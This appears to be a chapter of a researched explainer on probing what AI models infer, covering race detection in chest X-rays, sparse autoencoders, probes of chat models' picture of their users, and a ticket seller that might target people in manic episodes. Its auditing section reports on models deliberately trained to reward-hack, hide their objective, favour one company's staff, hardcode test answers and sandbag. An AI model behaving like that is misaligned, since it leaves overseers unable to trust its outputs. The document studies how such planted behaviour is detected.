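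Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays, totalling about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new images from the same collection. It was still between 0.96 and 0.98 when the team tested a network on a different collection from the one it was trained on, so one hospital's practices can't explain the result. Networks could also recognise race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other sources) and, less well, from mammograms (AUC 0.81).

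Radiologists widely believe that they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues call this belief "tacit" and don't report testing it, so their comparison between radiologists and the models is based on professional experience, including their own. One co-author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the team "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy for this task".

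### Ruling out the suspects

The team tested suspected signals in two ways. It gave a model only the suspected information, without the image, to see how well that predicted race. It also removed the information from the images, or compared patients who were alike in that respect, to see whether the networks could still predict race. The table shows the first kind of test.

| Information available to the model | AUC from this information | AUC from images |
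|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

**Body size** was also a poor explanation under the second test. Among patients with a similar body-mass index, the image networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99.

Some illnesses are more common in some racial groups, so the team tested whether the model was detecting race through disease. On X-rays with no recorded abnormality, the AUC for Black patients was 0.949, about the same as the 0.940 for all X-rays. But when the team trained a network on data with an equal mix of diseases in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for some of the drop, but disease might have contributed more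 than the other tests suggest.

**Bone density** differs on average between racial groups in some American studies. The team clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, and the networks still reached 0.96 and 0.94. The team could not check how much bone remained visible.

The team next tested **image regions** by dividing each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square barely changed the model's accuracy, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When the team covered the areas that had most influenced a prediction, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The signal was therefore not a marker in one corner or a feature of one organ.

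**Blurring and low resolution** lowered the AUC more. It was above 0.95 for images of at least 160 × 160 pixels and lower for smaller images, although prediction was still better than chance at 4 × 4, when an X-ray is 16 grey squares. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. Gichoya and colleagues write that noise did not mitigate the ability to detect race, which seems too strong given how much the AUC fell when noise was added.

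**Frequency filtering** separates coarse structure from fine texture. Mathematically, an image is a sum of waves, with long waves for the broad shapes and short ones for edges and grain. A low-pass filter keeps the long waves, and networks trained on the filtered images predicted race well until the images were very badly degraded. A high-pass filter keeps the short waves, and networks trained on those images predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The networks could therefore use either the broad shapes or the fine texture without needing both.

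This last result also shows a weakness in testing possible signals one at a time. If each of nine regions contains enough information, removing any one of them doesn't affect the model's performance, so an investigator could wrongly rule out all nine. Testing one at a time can also miss weak clues that are informative together. If the clues are independent and follow bell curves, as assumed in the earlier browsing example, about 220 clues as weak as body-mass index would together reach an AUC of 0.97. According to the study's abstract, race detection is not due to proxies, but the evidence better supports the statement in its discussion that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

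### How hospitals take the pictures

Gichoya and colleagues assumed that two of their hospitals had imaged patients of all races the same way. William Lotter questioned this in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) write in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that he identified technical factors, such as view position, as major contributors to race detection.

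The view position is the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients who can stand usually have their chest X-rayed from back to front, while hospitals use portable machines to X-ray sicker patients in bed from front to back. If one group has more bedside images, signs that an image was taken at the bedside become clues to race, and the model learns from how hospitals treated people, as with asthma and intensive care.

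The view can explain only part of the result. If 60% of one group's images were taken at the bedside, compared with 45% of another's, the view alone would give an AUC of only 0.575. Exposure, posture and processing could add further information, but these findings don't fully explain the AUC of 0.97.

Brightness is another part of the signal. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested whether the signal lay in the shades of grey instead of the physical structures, and Sutariya and Petersen report that they could identify race from a histogram, a count of how many pixels have each shade. Gichoya and colleagues had tested average brightness and found no signal (an AUC of 0.50). But two sets of images can have the same average and a different spread of shades, so that test ruled out average brightness but not brightness in general.

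Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, automated the search for an explanation. They trained a network to classify race and collected the X-rays that it confidently labelled White or Asian. Their system examines small samples from two such sets and proposes differences in words. It then scores each description c on the full sets, A and B:

s(c) = average match between c and the images in A − average match between c and the images in B

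The highest-scoring descriptions for the White set included implanted ports and breathing tubes in particular positions. For the Asian set, seven of the top ten emphasised normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction relies largely on non-biological confounders. But they didn't remove the tubes from the images to see whether the predictions changed, and the network they examined was only about 75% accurate. On a benchmark with known answers, their system ranked the right difference first 47% of the time. The system can find only differences that people have words for, so it may miss whatever signal remained in the high-pass images.

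The explanation may vary with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, including those from other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and less consistent between hospitals, and apparently relied on known confounders.

### Did removing the signal make diagnosis fairer?

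*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* raised the practical concern that a model may wrongly label some groups of patients healthy more often than others. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that models produce such gaps by using their ability to recognise race. Their experiments don't test this, because they show what a network can learn when trained to predict race, and a network trained to find pneumonia might ignore race.

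Sutariya and Petersen tested diagnostic networks more directly. They trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict race from the network's internal activations. They repeated this after altering the X-rays in three ways. The table shows the results on X-rays from a hospital whose images were not used to train the network. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

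| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacking out everything except the lungs and their margins | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race but left the gap as wide as before. Adjusting the contrast removed none, yet the gap narrowed slightly. Although cropping looks best, it left race just as readable at the hospital that supplied the training data, and the gap there was slightly wider (0.035 instead of 0.033). These changes in the gap are small enough to be due to chance. Sutariya and Petersen call cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcuts, but their figures don't show that it makes diagnosis reliably fairer.

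The gap may instead come from using the same cut-off for every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. The ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones did not differ significantly by race in any model. But the rate of false alarms at the shared cut-off did differ in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 images without the disease, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a group's scores are all 0.1 too low, a model can rank its members perfectly and still miss sick patients who score 0.45 instead of 0.55.

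Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the image-reading part of the model on racially balanced data, and even when they left that part untrained, with random weights. So a gap can arise even if the network hasn't learned to recognise race. Developers could adjust the cut-off without retraining the model, although Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test a remedy. They report that Lotter narrowed an underdiagnosis gap by choosing a separate cut-off for each X-ray view, which a hospital can do without using the patient's race.

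Corrections that work at one hospital may not work at another. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which models that were fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, who worked on that research, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough.

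### Altering an image to change the prediction

Elimination starts with a list of candidate signals. In a second method, a computer generates the candidates by producing counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the model's prediction. Experts then describe what changed. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to eight tasks, including predicting race from chest X-rays.

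The researchers first train a classifier and continue only if its AUC is above roughly 0.8, since explaining a model that has learned little isn't useful. They then train an image generator called StylEx, which turns each image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Training penalises StylEx if the rebuilt image looks different from the original or if the classifier responds to it differently. The second penalty helps preserve faint details that the classifier relies on, which an ordinary generator might discard.

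The program then changes one number at a time and measures the effect:

Δⱼ = C(G(s + kσⱼeⱼ)) − C(G(s))

Here s is the list of numbers for an image, G rebuilds an image from it, and C is the classifier's prediction. The term kσⱼeⱼ shifts only number j, by a fixed multiple k of its usual spread, σⱼ. For each number, the team counts how often this shift changes the prediction by more than 0.15, then keeps the numbers with the highest counts. It discards any number whose shift raises the prediction in some images and lowers it in others. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then looks at the altered images and discusses what each remaining number controls.

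For some tasks the signal was easy to recognise. A model for detecting low haemoglobin from photographs of eyes gave higher scores when the generator added eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the model was using make-up as a proxy for sex.

The results for race were harder to interpret. The predicted probability that a patient was Black rose when the bones stood out more, and fell when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher. The link to bone seems to conflict with the clipping test, but a model can use bone when it is visible and still predict race without it when it isn't. The panel warned against treating the difference as biological, since environment and living conditions also affect bone.

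High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays. The panel had expected more of these X-rays among Black patients, who are in hospital more often, so it had expected the opposite effect. It then noticed that White patients had relatively more bedside images in this dataset. This explanation may be right, but it needs a separate test because the experts found it after seeing the result. The team could, for instance, retrain the classifier with equal shares of bedside images for Black and White patients and check whether the collarbones still mattered.

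Lang and colleagues present their method as a source of hypotheses, not proof of a cause. In some cases the experts could see a change but couldn't describe or explain it. Large alterations can produce unrealistic images, and *TACE* (2024) objects that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ itself. If the generator changes several things at once, the experts may name the most familiar one and miss the one that changed the prediction.

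### A signal that doctors learned to see

Photographs of the retina are a more successful example. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a model trained on 84,743 photographs predicted a person's sex with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no visible difference between the sexes. One hint about where to look was that, on photographs from another clinic, the model was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of those with disease of the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

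In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used such a model to look for features that people could recognise, then tested whether doctors could learn them. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were no better at telling male from female retinas than chance, or than 31 people without expertise. After the researchers taught them the new features, their performance improved with an effect size (d) of 2.63, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

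The test before training was needed to rule out the possibility that the doctors could already recognize sex from retinal images without anyone having noticed. The comparison with non-experts also shows that ordinary experience with retinas hadn't taught the doctors to do this. Their improvement shows that the features carry information about sex and that people can see them, but not that the features account for most of the model's accuracy.

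Generated images can suggest the wrong feature even here. In the study by Lang and colleagues, more visible blood vessels behind the retina made the model more likely to predict a man, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. The panel suspected a quirk of the dataset, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in it.

### The same tests on a purchase history

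The seller of Las Vegas tickets could run similar elimination tests on its customers' records.

| Test on X-rays | Equivalent for purchases | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Use body-mass index alone | Use total spending alone | How much, but not when or on what |
| Keep one square of the grid | Keep one week or one type of product | One part of the history |
| Lower the resolution | Round every time to the nearest day | Daily spending, without the hour |
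| Low-pass filter | Replace daily spending with a four-week average | Slow trends |
| High-pass filter | Subtract that average from each day | Sudden bursts |

If removing the hour of purchase made predictions of ticket sales much worse, the time of day would be worth investigating as a signal. If the predictions hardly changed, the seller would still need to remove suspected signals in pairs and larger groups, since other records could contain the same information.

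The seller would also have to choose between retraining the model after each change and testing the existing one. Retraining shows whether the remaining data still contain a useful signal. Testing the existing model shows whether it depends on what the seller removed, but the model may fail only because the altered records differ from the ones it was trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues knew each patient's recorded race, while the seller knows only who bought a ticket. The seller's tests could show that bursts of night-time spending raise the score. It would then know that the model uses these bursts, but not what they mean. The seller's data may well contain such a signal, because racial information, at least, is not found only in images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone.

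A generator can also produce counterfactuals for purchase records. Suppose it moves eight of a customer's 60 monthly purchases from the evening to after 2 a.m., and her score rises from 4% to 11%. A computer can list those eight changes exactly, which it can't do for a subtle change in an X-ray, but a person will have difficulty judging them.

A radiologist who has seen thousands of chests notices at once when a heart is too large, but nobody has comparable experience of purchase histories, so a list of 60 altered purchases looks much like any other. Impossible purchase histories are also harder to spot than impossible X-rays. A misplaced collarbone looks wrong, but a customer buying petrol in Leeds an hour after paying for lunch in Lisbon may go unnoticed. The generator may also work less well on purchase histories. Lang and colleagues found that theirs worked well on standardised images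 but could struggle with more varied ones, and customers' lives vary at least as much as photographs do.

It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Moving 50 grocery purchases by an hour may mean nothing, while adding one pregnancy test greatly changes what the history suggests about the shopper. Even a realistic change is ambiguous, because the altered history would be the same for a night nurse as for someone entering a manic episode.

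The seller could make the judgement less subjective by borrowing a method from the retinal study. Clinicians would first describe the generated change in writing, for example as "several purchases after 2 a.m. by someone who normally shops in the evening". They would then look at pairs of real histories from consenting patients, one from the week before an episode and one from a stable week, and use the description to say which was which. With 40 pairs, someone guessing would get about 20 right, and would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time. A poor score could mean either that the pattern has nothing to do with mania or that the description missed the part that does. To find out which, researchers could score the same histories with the model's internal version of the pattern, if they can isolate it with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

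## Naming the features inside a neural network

The patterns a neural network learns are unlabeled, and its individual units are hard to name because one unit usually responds to several unrelated things. For example, a single unit might be active for late-night visits, Portuguese text and refund requests. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the units' activations as a few features at a time, which people can more easily inspect. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used one to find which properties of a headline predict clicks, without specifying the properties in advance.

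### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team first used a model from OpenAI to turn each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that captures much of its meaning. None of these numbers has a clear interpretation alone. The sparse autoencoder converts the embedding e into feature values z, then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₀) + b₁))

ê = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise ‖e − ê‖², the squared difference between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. The network has roughly a thousand features but can use only a few for any one headline.

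Another common design, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, leaves out TopK and adds a penalty to the loss instead:

L = ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes feature use. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the network represents a headline with two features, at values 3 and 1, leaving an error of 0.5. The loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.9. Adding a third feature at 0.5 might reduce the error to 0.47, but the penalty would rise from 0.4 to 0.45 and the loss to 0.92, so training would leave that feature off.

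Sparsity helps because each headline covers only a few of the many subjects found in a large collection. A feature that stands for one recurring subject helps rebuild the headlines that mention it and can stay at zero for the rest. In practice, many features do represent a single recurring subject, though the loss does not require a feature to match an idea that people have a word for.

### From clicks to named hypotheses

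The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that had shown visitors one of two headlines for the same article, chosen at random. After training the autoencoder, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression that used the feature values to predict which headline got more clicks. This regression also had a penalty that pushed the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, and the team adjusted the penalty until 20 features remained.

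The team then used a language model, GPT-4o, to describe each feature. They gave it ten texts in which the feature was strongly active and ten in which it was weakly active, and asked it to name something present in the first ten and absent from the others. They generated three descriptions per feature, had a cheaper model mark which of 200 texts matched each description, and kept the description with the highest F1 score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains another way to score a description, in which a language model predicts the feature's activations from the description alone and the researchers correlate its predictions with the real activations.

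For the final test, the cheaper model labeled about 4,400 headlines not used in earlier steps with the descriptions that applied to each. The team then checked whether those labels predicted clicks. This test did not use the autoencoder's values, so a description that misrepresented its feature would probably fail. Because there were 20 hypotheses, each had to reach p < 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05.

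Fifteen of the 20 passed. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock were 16 percentage points more likely to win their comparison than headlines that didn't, and those that included a question to the reader were 12 points less likely. The team repeated the exercise, predicting ratings from restaurant reviews and speakers' parties from speeches in the US Congress. It compared the results with those of three other methods. BERTopic groups texts by topic. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name the network's units. HypoGeniC uses a language model to generate hypotheses directly from examples.

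| Method | Significant headline hypotheses (of 20) | AUC for headlines | Significant on all three datasets (of 60) | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 0.69 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 20 | $11.02 |

The sparse autoencoder's advantage is smaller in prediction than in the number of findings. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restates a low rating. The sparse autoencoder found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Fifteen specific leads are more useful than a small gain in AUC to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for.

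They are still only leads. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so differences between the headlines caused the differences in clicks, but two headlines usually differ in several ways. One that mentions shock may also be vaguer about what happened, and the vagueness might attract the clicks. Movva and colleagues didn't rewrite headlines to add or remove a single property.

They did prove how much predictive power a description can lose. Let S be the gap between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent. If Z marks the texts where the feature is active and Ẑ the texts that fit its description, then

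|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Precision is how often the feature is active in texts that fit the description, and recall is how often the description fits texts where the feature is active. Suppose both are 90%, and the feature and the description are each absent from 95% of texts. The right-hand side is then 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. If the feature separates outcomes by 0.30, its description must separate them by at least 0.19. An accurate description therefore keeps most of the feature's predictive power. The theorem doesn't explain why the feature predicts the outcome.

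The headline study also analysed people's clicks rather than a model's decisions. To study a ticket seller's model, an auditor could replace the clicks with the model's scores and look for features that tend to appear with high scores. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents such a system, which relates features to a text classifier's predictions and errors. But a feature may appear with high scores without influencing them. To test whether the model uses the feature, the auditor has to find it in the model's own activations, change it there and see whether the score changes.

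### When the concept is already known

A probe is a simpler tool for reading activations. Suppose researchers have 1,000 conversations and know which ones came from teenagers. They run a chat model on each conversation, record its activations x at one layer, and fit

p = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. If p is accurate on new conversations, the activations contain information about whether the user is a teenager. Sutariya and Petersen used a probe like this to look for race in diagnostic networks.

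Training a probe to detect teenagers requires labelled examples, so someone must already have thought to look for them. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and can reveal a pattern that nobody had considered.

A sparse autoencoder's features are each closer to a single idea than a raw activation is, but adding probes trained on them did not improve results overall in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the researchers trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and other probes on the sparse features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then compared the results of choosing the method that did best on validation data, with and without the sparse-feature probes among the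 options. Including those probes made the average result slightly worse.

The team expected sparse features to be more useful when data are poor, so it also tried very small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Sparse features did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. When the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language, the sparse-feature probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

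Wu and colleagues ran another evaluation, which covered 500 concepts. According to Peng and colleagues, four other methods detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder did, including simply asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting a model to write about a chosen concept also worked better than turning up a sparse feature. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

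Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests begin with a concept that someone has already named. An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage. They argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts that nobody has named, and that mistakes matter less there because researchers can check each proposed concept afterwards without relying on the feature. In one of their examples, researchers used sparse features to find which properties of chatbot replies human raters had preferred, and toxicity was unexpectedly among them. A company that trains on user ratings could run the same analysis before training to see which properties users rate highly.

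The distinction is reasonable, but the reply comes from the inventors of the headline method, and the evidence against sparse autoencoders extends beyond known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels, which an investigator may not know about beforehand. The features seemed helpful at first, but simpler methods then gave similar results. The headline study is still good evidence for the reply because it compared several ways of finding unknown concepts on the same data. A company that already suspects its model uses late-night activity should still start with an ordinary probe.

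### A chat model's picture of its user

Probes can show what a chat model has inferred about the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. They had no real conversations with reliable labels, so they used language models to write conversations for imaginary users of each type. They added an unfinished sentence about the attribute to the end of each conversation and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on new conversations of the same kind.

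The team then changed the activations while the model wrote its answer. It took the weights of a second set of probes as a direction, v, and added a multiple of it to the activations, x + Nv, at ten of the network's layers. For each attribute, it asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user. GPT-4 compared the answers produced under opposite settings and correctly matched them to their settings at least 93% of the time. Asked how to travel to Hawaii, the unaltered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, its answer stated that there were no direct flights. The question was worded the same both times, so the change to the activations had changed the answer.

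Invented users may reveal their attributes more clearly than real users do. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that explicitly stated the user's attributes, then tested them on natural conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' average F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.43. The natural conversations had no true labels, so the lower score measures agreement with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user.

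Holmov and colleagues train on those answers directly. One copy of the model processes a conversation, and a small trainable layer compresses the resulting activations into 128 numbers. A second copy receives those numbers through another trainable layer, along with a question about the user, such as their level of education, but not the conversation itself. Training adjusts the two layers until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it is given the conversation. The numbers must therefore carry what the model has inferred about the user, whether or not the inference is right.

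By changing these numbers, the team switched 78% of Llama's answers about an attribute to a chosen value. The same kind of change to the original activations switched 21%, and a random change switched 13%. The edits were not very precise, since on average they also switched 37% of the answers about other attributes. Edits also changed film recommendations and the main character of a story. Changing what the model had inferred about a user's intentions affected whether it refused requests. One of the 13 attributes was how much the user trusts AI, which is close to the dependence of some users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

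Research on users' emotions is newer. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's prompt remains detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of words or word fragments into its reply. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes probes trained on social media posts labelled for depressive symptoms, using either single posts or several posts by the same user. Neither paper covers mania, and detecting low mood in a text does not show that a model exploits it.

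In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to describe the likely state of mind of people who had posted about their personal conflicts. When the poster was in the wrong, the phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini's. The team also had models rate each user on nine scales, such as how much the user was seeking emotional support, and trained probes to predict these ratings from the models' activations. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions made the models less sycophantic, so the models' assumption that users need comfort seems to be part of the cause.

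Cheng and colleagues predicted that raising the value for one of the nine directions, "the user is seeking objectivity", would make a model flatter less, but it made the model flatter more. Perhaps the direction also represented something else, such as the user's confidence. The direction's name came from the scale used to train the probe and was a poor guide to its effect.

### Recommendation models

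The ticket seller's model learns from purchases and page views rather than conversations, much as recommendation systems do. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a recommender trained only on which users interacted with which items. The researchers inserted an autoencoder between the part of the recommender that compresses a user's history and the part that turns the compressed history into recommendations. They found that most of the resulting features corresponded to single concepts and that activating chosen features steered the recommendations.

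*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) does something similar for systems that store a separate embedding for each user and each item. It lists content filtering and "targeted item promotion" among the uses. A company could use a feature for casino games to keep casino advertisements away from a user, or to show more of them to the people whose histories activate it.

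Features are harder to name in these models than in headlines. With films or books, researchers can match a feature to genres and tags, but a state such as sleeplessness has no tag. Researchers might leave a feature that tracked it unnamed, or name it after whatever products sleepless people buy.

### Blind tests with a planted secret

A researcher who already knows what a model has learned can easily find a feature that seems to show it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its replies were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

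Four teams are too few to show which tools work best, because teams also differ in skill and luck, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

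The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for a text, which the suspect model then continued, so it required no access to the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. They did help the investigator identify one model's sceptical outputs about AI regulation, in eight of 16 runs instead of one, but with three other tools it did so in 14 or 15 runs.

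The planted behaviour most like selective targeting was favouritism toward researchers at Anthropic, the AI company. The model gave them purely positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or altered the model's activations helped to find this. The investigator succeeded when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, a technique introduced by Marks and colleagues. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The sparse autoencoder analysed the model's activations on 50 general prompts. If none of them seemed to come from an Anthropic researcher, the relevant feature may never have been active.

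In another failed investigation, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder turned up the right clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

A stronger investigator might have made the connection. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them leaves concentrated traces. But in a separate game by Taylor and colleagues, teams without access to a model's internals couldn't tell which models were deliberately underperforming, which suggests that conversation isn't always enough.

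### "Night-time travel shoppers"

Suppose the ticket seller trains a sparse autoencoder on its model's activations and notices that the model gives high scores when one feature is active. The feature is most active for users searching for flights at 4 a.m. A language model compares the histories of ten such users with those of ten others and labels the feature "night-time travel shoppers".

The feature is active for 1,000 users. Sixty of them are in or near a manic episode, and the other 940 are nurses finishing a shift, parents of newborns and people with jet lag. Twelve of the 60 buy a ticket, as do 19 of the 940. That means 3.1% of the group buys, and if the site average is 1%, the seller has found a valuable audience. Nearly two-fifths of the group's purchases come from the 6% who are ill.

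The label is accurate, since all 1,000 users shop for travel at night. It would get a high F1 score and keep predicting purchases in new data, as we would expect from the theorem on descriptions. An employee who reviewed the results would have no reason to look further.

A label can also leave out part of the pattern. The feature may be active only for people who have recently started being awake at 4 a.m. Another 500 nurses who have shopped at that hour for years would fit the label without activating the feature. Including them would lower the label's precision to 67% and its F1 score to 0.8, a sign that the label is missing something. The scoring procedure in the headline study would miss these nurses because it compares strong activations with weak ones and excludes cases where the feature is inactive. Those cases are easy to add, and with the nurses included, a better label would be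 "people who have recently begun shopping for travel at night".

Better scoring can't show whether the 60 people are ill. A second company could have exactly the same records even if its 60 people weren't ill but had fallen in love with people in another time zone. The activations, the label, its score and the ticket sales would be the same at both companies, so no calculation on those records could distinguish the two, however good the autoencoder or the language model.

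A language model might still suggest mania, since its training data includes plenty of psychiatry, but the procedure would reject that description. "People in or near a manic episode" fits only 60 of the 1,000 users for whom the feature is active, so its recall is 6% and its F1 score is at most 0.11. "Night-time travel shoppers" would score much higher. The scoring favors the description that fits the most users, but the auditor needs to know about a small minority of them.

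### Evidence from outside the model

The shopping histories and clinical records of consenting patients, proposed earlier, would provide the most direct evidence. Suppose researchers ran the seller's model on these histories and found the feature active in 30 of 100 weeks just before or during an episode, but in only 3 of 100 stable weeks. That would link the feature to episodes. Because both sets of weeks came from the same patients, a lasting difference between patients and other people couldn't explain the result. "Night-time travel shoppers" would still be the better description of the whole group, but the company would know that its audience includes people who are becoming ill.

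Users' later behavior is weaker evidence, but the seller may already have a record of it. A nurse's late hours continue for months, while jet lag fades within days. A manic episode lasts longer than jet lag but eventually ends, and it may leave cancelled bookings and disputed card payments. If many of the buyers showed this last pattern, the seller would have reason to ask clinicians, though people who book on impulse for other reasons also cancel.

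The seller could also test the innocent explanations. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the headline method so that researchers can name other factors to account for when selecting features. The seller might name shift work and recent travel between time zones. If the feature still predicted purchases after accounting for both, they wouldn't fully explain the link. The method can't account for a factor that nobody names or records, so new parents could still explain it.

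Setting the feature to zero would show only whether the model relies on it. If the seller also had the patients' histories, it could check whether the model still gives unusually high scores in the weeks around an episode. If so, the model is using other features to identify the same people.

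## Sky Betting and Gaming: the law on marketing to vulnerable people

A British gambler has used the courts to obtain some of the kinds of records that outsiders lack in the DraftKings dispute. The gambler, called RTM in court to protect his identity, sued Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), an online betting and casino business, over its marketing to him between 2017 and early 2019, when he was a problem gambler. SBG belongs to Flutter, which also owns FanDuel, according to Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler's Data, Court Rules* (2025). The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2026.

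### What SBG's records showed

RTM began by asking SBG for the data it held about him, as British law entitles anyone to do. The lawsuit then forced the company to disclose much more, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. SBG held about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Its marketing team used propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to respond in a certain way. Customers' responses to one campaign helped shape the next. The company built its customer profiles mainly from transactions.

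SBG's modelling identified RTM as a "high-value" customer. He said he received an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). SBG also had a system that stopped marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but it never flagged him. The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that he could not realistically have reached the system's financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get. The deposit thresholds that DraftKings follows have the same weakness.

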